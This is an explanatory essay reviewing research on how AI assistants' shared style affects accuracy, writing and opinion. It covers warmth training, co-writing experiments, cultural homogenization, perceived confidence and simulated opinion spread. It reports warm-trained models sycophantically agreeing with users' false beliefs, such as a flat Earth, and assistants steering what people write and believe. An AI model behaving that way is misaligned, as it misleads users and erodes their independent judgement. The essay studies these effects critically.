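Retraining assistants to give more varied answers is worthwhile only if their sameness affects people. Much of what rival assistants share is style, such as a friendly opening and fluent, orderly prose. Researchers have tested how changing that style affects a model's accuracy, and have studied what people write and believe when AI helps them write.

### A test for harmless style

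A shared style is harmless if a company can change it without altering what an answer asserts, what it omits or what readers come to believe. A warmer tone fails this test if the assistant then stops correcting residents who have misread the law, because that changes what the answer asserts. More assured wording also fails if it leads residents to believe the same claims more firmly.

The assistants' style has bad effects fairly often in the experiments, but it seems to matter less than substance, because most of the harm comes from something that accompanies the style, such as a factual error or a more extreme opinion. Changing the tone also wouldn't restore a housing policy that every assistant leaves out.

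### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model's tone can change without its answers changing. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or accuracy. The rewritten replies were more empathetic and informal, and validated the user more. The researchers then trained five models on them, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

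The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, which is about 74 extra mistakes per thousand questions. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so the average is lower than the headline suggests.) The gap depended on what else the user said:

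| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Such agreement is an example of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

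Retraining can damage a model whatever the tone of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this explains little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

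The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that checked only those results would have concluded that the new tone was safe. This matters for the safety floor because a change of style can make medical answers less reliable while leaving refusals largely unchanged.

A company can also make a model warmer through its system prompt, without retraining it. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, though it reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. Commercial developers may use more careful methods, and the researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. It is still unclear whether that would preserve both qualities.

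These mistakes wouldn't necessarily push everyone towards the same view. If two residents had opposite misconceptions about rent control, a sycophantic assistant might tell each they were right. A warm style shared by every company would then weaken users' protection without making their opinions more alike.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early experiment on writing with AI. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote alone, and others had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed both the opinions people expressed, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

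The model behind that assistant is now very old, and commercial assistants don't usually have secret instructions to take a side. The experiment showed that suggestions can shift opinions, but not how. To learn how, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions. They also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

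A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers then switched from developing their own thought to judging the suggestion. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one recalled. Many accepted any suggestion they broadly agreed with, including points they wouldn't have raised themselves. They still felt in control because they could delete the text later.

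The assistant's topics appeared in the essays. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words the writers typed themselves.

Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions partly on what the writer had already typed, so somebody who was about to write about addiction anyway would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because writers didn't choose their assistant. The critical assistant led to more text about bullying and loneliness, and the positive assistant led to more about global connections.

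Writers often reworded a suggestion to sound like themselves but kept its point. One described this as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Some who rejected a suggestion then argued against it, so it still influenced their choice of topic.

Each group covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. But the two assistants pushed in opposite directions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when rival assistants agree. The models in *Argument Collapse* mostly agreed, but they wrote whole essays rather than completing other people's sentences.

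### Indian writers and American suggestions

An assistant can favor one culture without being told to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

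With the suggestions, essays from the same country became more alike, and the Indians' essays became more like the Americans'. Text from the assistant made up about 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups wrote faster, but the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

Some of the changes altered what people claimed about themselves, such as accepting "pizza" as a favorite food. Others were closer to framing, as when Indian participants described their own food and festivals the way a Western visitor might. Nobody checked whether the participants' tastes had changed, so the experiment shows that what people wrote became narrower, but not necessarily what they thought.

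The study was also small. Only 24 Indians wrote without AI, and their 1,104 similarity scores came from comparing the same 96 essays in pairs, so the scores are far from independent. The paper also reports that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did (63.5% compared with 59.4%). That difference isn't statistically significant, because the test treated 100 resamplings of the same essays as new data, and the real margin of error is larger than the gap.

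### Making writers sound surer than they are

Assistants from rival companies have similar effects on how writers come across. In the largest of these experiments, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the same person's rating, bullet points or full text. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

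About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 9.6 points more optimistic. The assistants often hedge in their own answers, but in this setting that convention didn't carry over into the text that users might publish.

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Their ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities the researchers measured. Writers who had seemed unsure of themselves were rated about 18 points more confident with AI assistance, while those who had already seemed confident gained about 3. That may be fairer to people who write poorly, but readers also lose a clue to how strongly someone holds a view.

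Using a different company's model would have made little difference. All three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of the 20 qualities with a numerical scale, and by almost the same amount on average (8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points). This is good evidence that a writing style shared by rival assistants changes how readers see people.

To test whether readers also behaved differently, the researchers gave new readers 20 pence and let them send some of it to a paragraph's writer. Readers were told that the money would triple and that the writer could return part of it, so a larger transfer meant more trust. AI-assisted writers got 1.6 pence more. In another experiment, the AI's paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the opinion expressed, on a scale of 0 to 100. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but was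 not significant where it had barely changed this.

These experiments varied more than tone. Readers found the AI's paragraphs 23 points more informative, so better arguments may explain some of the trust and persuasion. In the condition closest to a pure change of style, the AI rewrote a complete paragraph. Readers' impressions then shifted by 4.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 when the AI had only a numerical rating to work from. So roughly half of the effect remained when the writer had supplied the content, although a rewrite can still add or drop an argument.

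Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop the AI from making people seem more extreme. Warning the writers didn't lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve their position had no significant effect. In a third approach, the model wrote several versions, and a program picked the one it predicted would best match how readers saw the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the paragraphs seemed less clear and less confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%.

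The likely reason is that readers take confident prose as a sign of strong opinions. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.60. Writers want to sound confident but not extreme, and a company can't easily make their prose sound more confident without also making it sound more extreme. This is the clearest case of a style that fails the test because of its effect on readers.

### From edited posts to collective opinion

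A small change to each post could matter more if people influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how AI changes posts and used a mathematical model to estimate how those changes would affect opinions.

Nine language models drafted or improved posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Programs then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Models from all five families tended to move posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The score reflects how confidently the programs classified a post, so a clearer post could get a more extreme score without expressing a stronger opinion. But greater clarity should move the two sides apart, and posts from both sides moved the same way.

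The researchers also tested a feature of the social network X that uses Grok to explain other people's posts. They gave it 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's comments supported the anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often. Without X's instruction asking for "challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer significant. When other models edited posts, they mostly moved them in favor of abortion rights, so two AI features could push users of the same network in opposite directions.

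The results about collective opinion come from the mathematical model. Each simulated person keeps part of their starting opinion and takes the rest from the posts they see, which AI has edited:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts seen

Here λ is the person's stubbornness. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the direct effect of one round of editing multiplied by this factor:

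(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The number m is the share of an opinion that survives the editing. Suppose m is 0.9 and one round of editing moves the average opinion by 2 points out of 100. With a λ of 0.3, the factor is about 1.9, and the final shift is nearly 4 points. With a λ of 0.1, the factor is 4.7, and the shift is more than 9 points. If people are stubborn enough to have a λ of 0.6, the factor is about 0.6, so the network weakens the effect.

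Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. Across the settings they tried, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the direct effect. They made up the users' starting opinions and stubbornness, and the simulated users never learned to discount edited posts. The researchers measured biased editing, but they didn't measure any change in human opinion.

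### What a hedge does to a reader

Hedges also change what people believe, sometimes for the better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers.

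Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. This doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better, since the difference between the two could itself be due to chance. But the result makes it risky to assume that all caveats protect users equally well, even when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Seemingly stylistic differences in wording may determine whether readers notice the warning.

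In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, but their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence.

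A cleaner experiment would compare warm, cold and hedged versions of the rent-control answer that make the same claims and list the same policies, and would also test a version that keeps the tone but leaves out a policy. The researchers would then ask residents what they believed and which policies they could name. This would show directly how much style matters compared with substance.

### Resistance and new variety

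Many of these effects are small. A shift of 1.4 points out of 100 after reading one paragraph is unlikely to change anyone's vote, and small effects may also fade, as they tended to in the Australian study of climate sceptics. But Liu Xia's *AI与人* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* feature about whether AI is making culture more uniform, describes surveys on social media and the death penalty in which an opinionated assistant's influence was still visible weeks later. The report doesn't give the size of the effect.

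Liu reports that a growing number of people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, because they don't want readers to mistake their writing for a machine's. This could preserve variety in style without preserving it in substance. Someone who deletes "delve" from a draft about housing may still keep the assistant's list of policies, as some of the interviewed writers kept its ideas while changing its words.

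Some researchers expect new variety to appear. Liu cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that new small-scale cultures have kept emerging during globalization even as the number of languages has fallen. This is a reason to doubt that the loss will be total, but it doesn't show that new cultures will appear as quickly as AI erodes existing ones.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that sameness within fields could increase variety overall. If AI turns specialist knowledge into standard pieces that outsiders can use, people can combine ideas from distant fields. A city planner might borrow a method from epidemiology, for example. The argument is theoretical, and it holds only if people look outside their own field, which those who accept the first suggestion are unlikely to do.

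### Narrower text and narrower opinion

Text seems to have become more uniform. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study which found that writing style in scientific journals, local news and social media became much less varied after ChatGPT's release. A second study, of 740,249 hours of recorded content, found that people were saying words ChatGPT favors, such as "meticulous", more often. According to Liu, another study, of more than 400,000 scientific articles, found that both their style and their content had become more alike.

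Even for text, the cause is hard to establish. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the researcher Tom Juzek warns that it is very difficult to prove that AI made the words it uses often more popular, because languages also change without it.

Uniform text does not by itself show that opinions are uniform. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that differences in expression reflect deeper differences in thinking, so losing variety in expression puts variety in thinking at risk. But readers also learn about a writer's background and personality from style. If AI removes those signs, a society could look more uniform than it is, even if its opinions were as varied as before.

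None of the researchers discussed here measured whether a whole society's opinions had become more alike. The experiments by Jakesch, Röttger and their colleagues measured individuals' opinions shortly after they had written or read something, and the studies of journals and social media measured text. The simulated networks come closest, but their main result is a shift in average opinion, which can happen without opinions becoming more alike.

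If support for rent control in a city rose from 40% to 60%, the average opinion would have changed a great deal, but residents would be exactly as divided as before. If residents who used to propose six housing policies now proposed only two, their opinions would have narrowed, even if support for rent control hadn't changed. A yes-or-no poll repeated every year would miss that narrowing. To detect it, pollsters would have to ask people to name policies in their own words, and compare heavy users of assistants with similar people who don't use them heavily.
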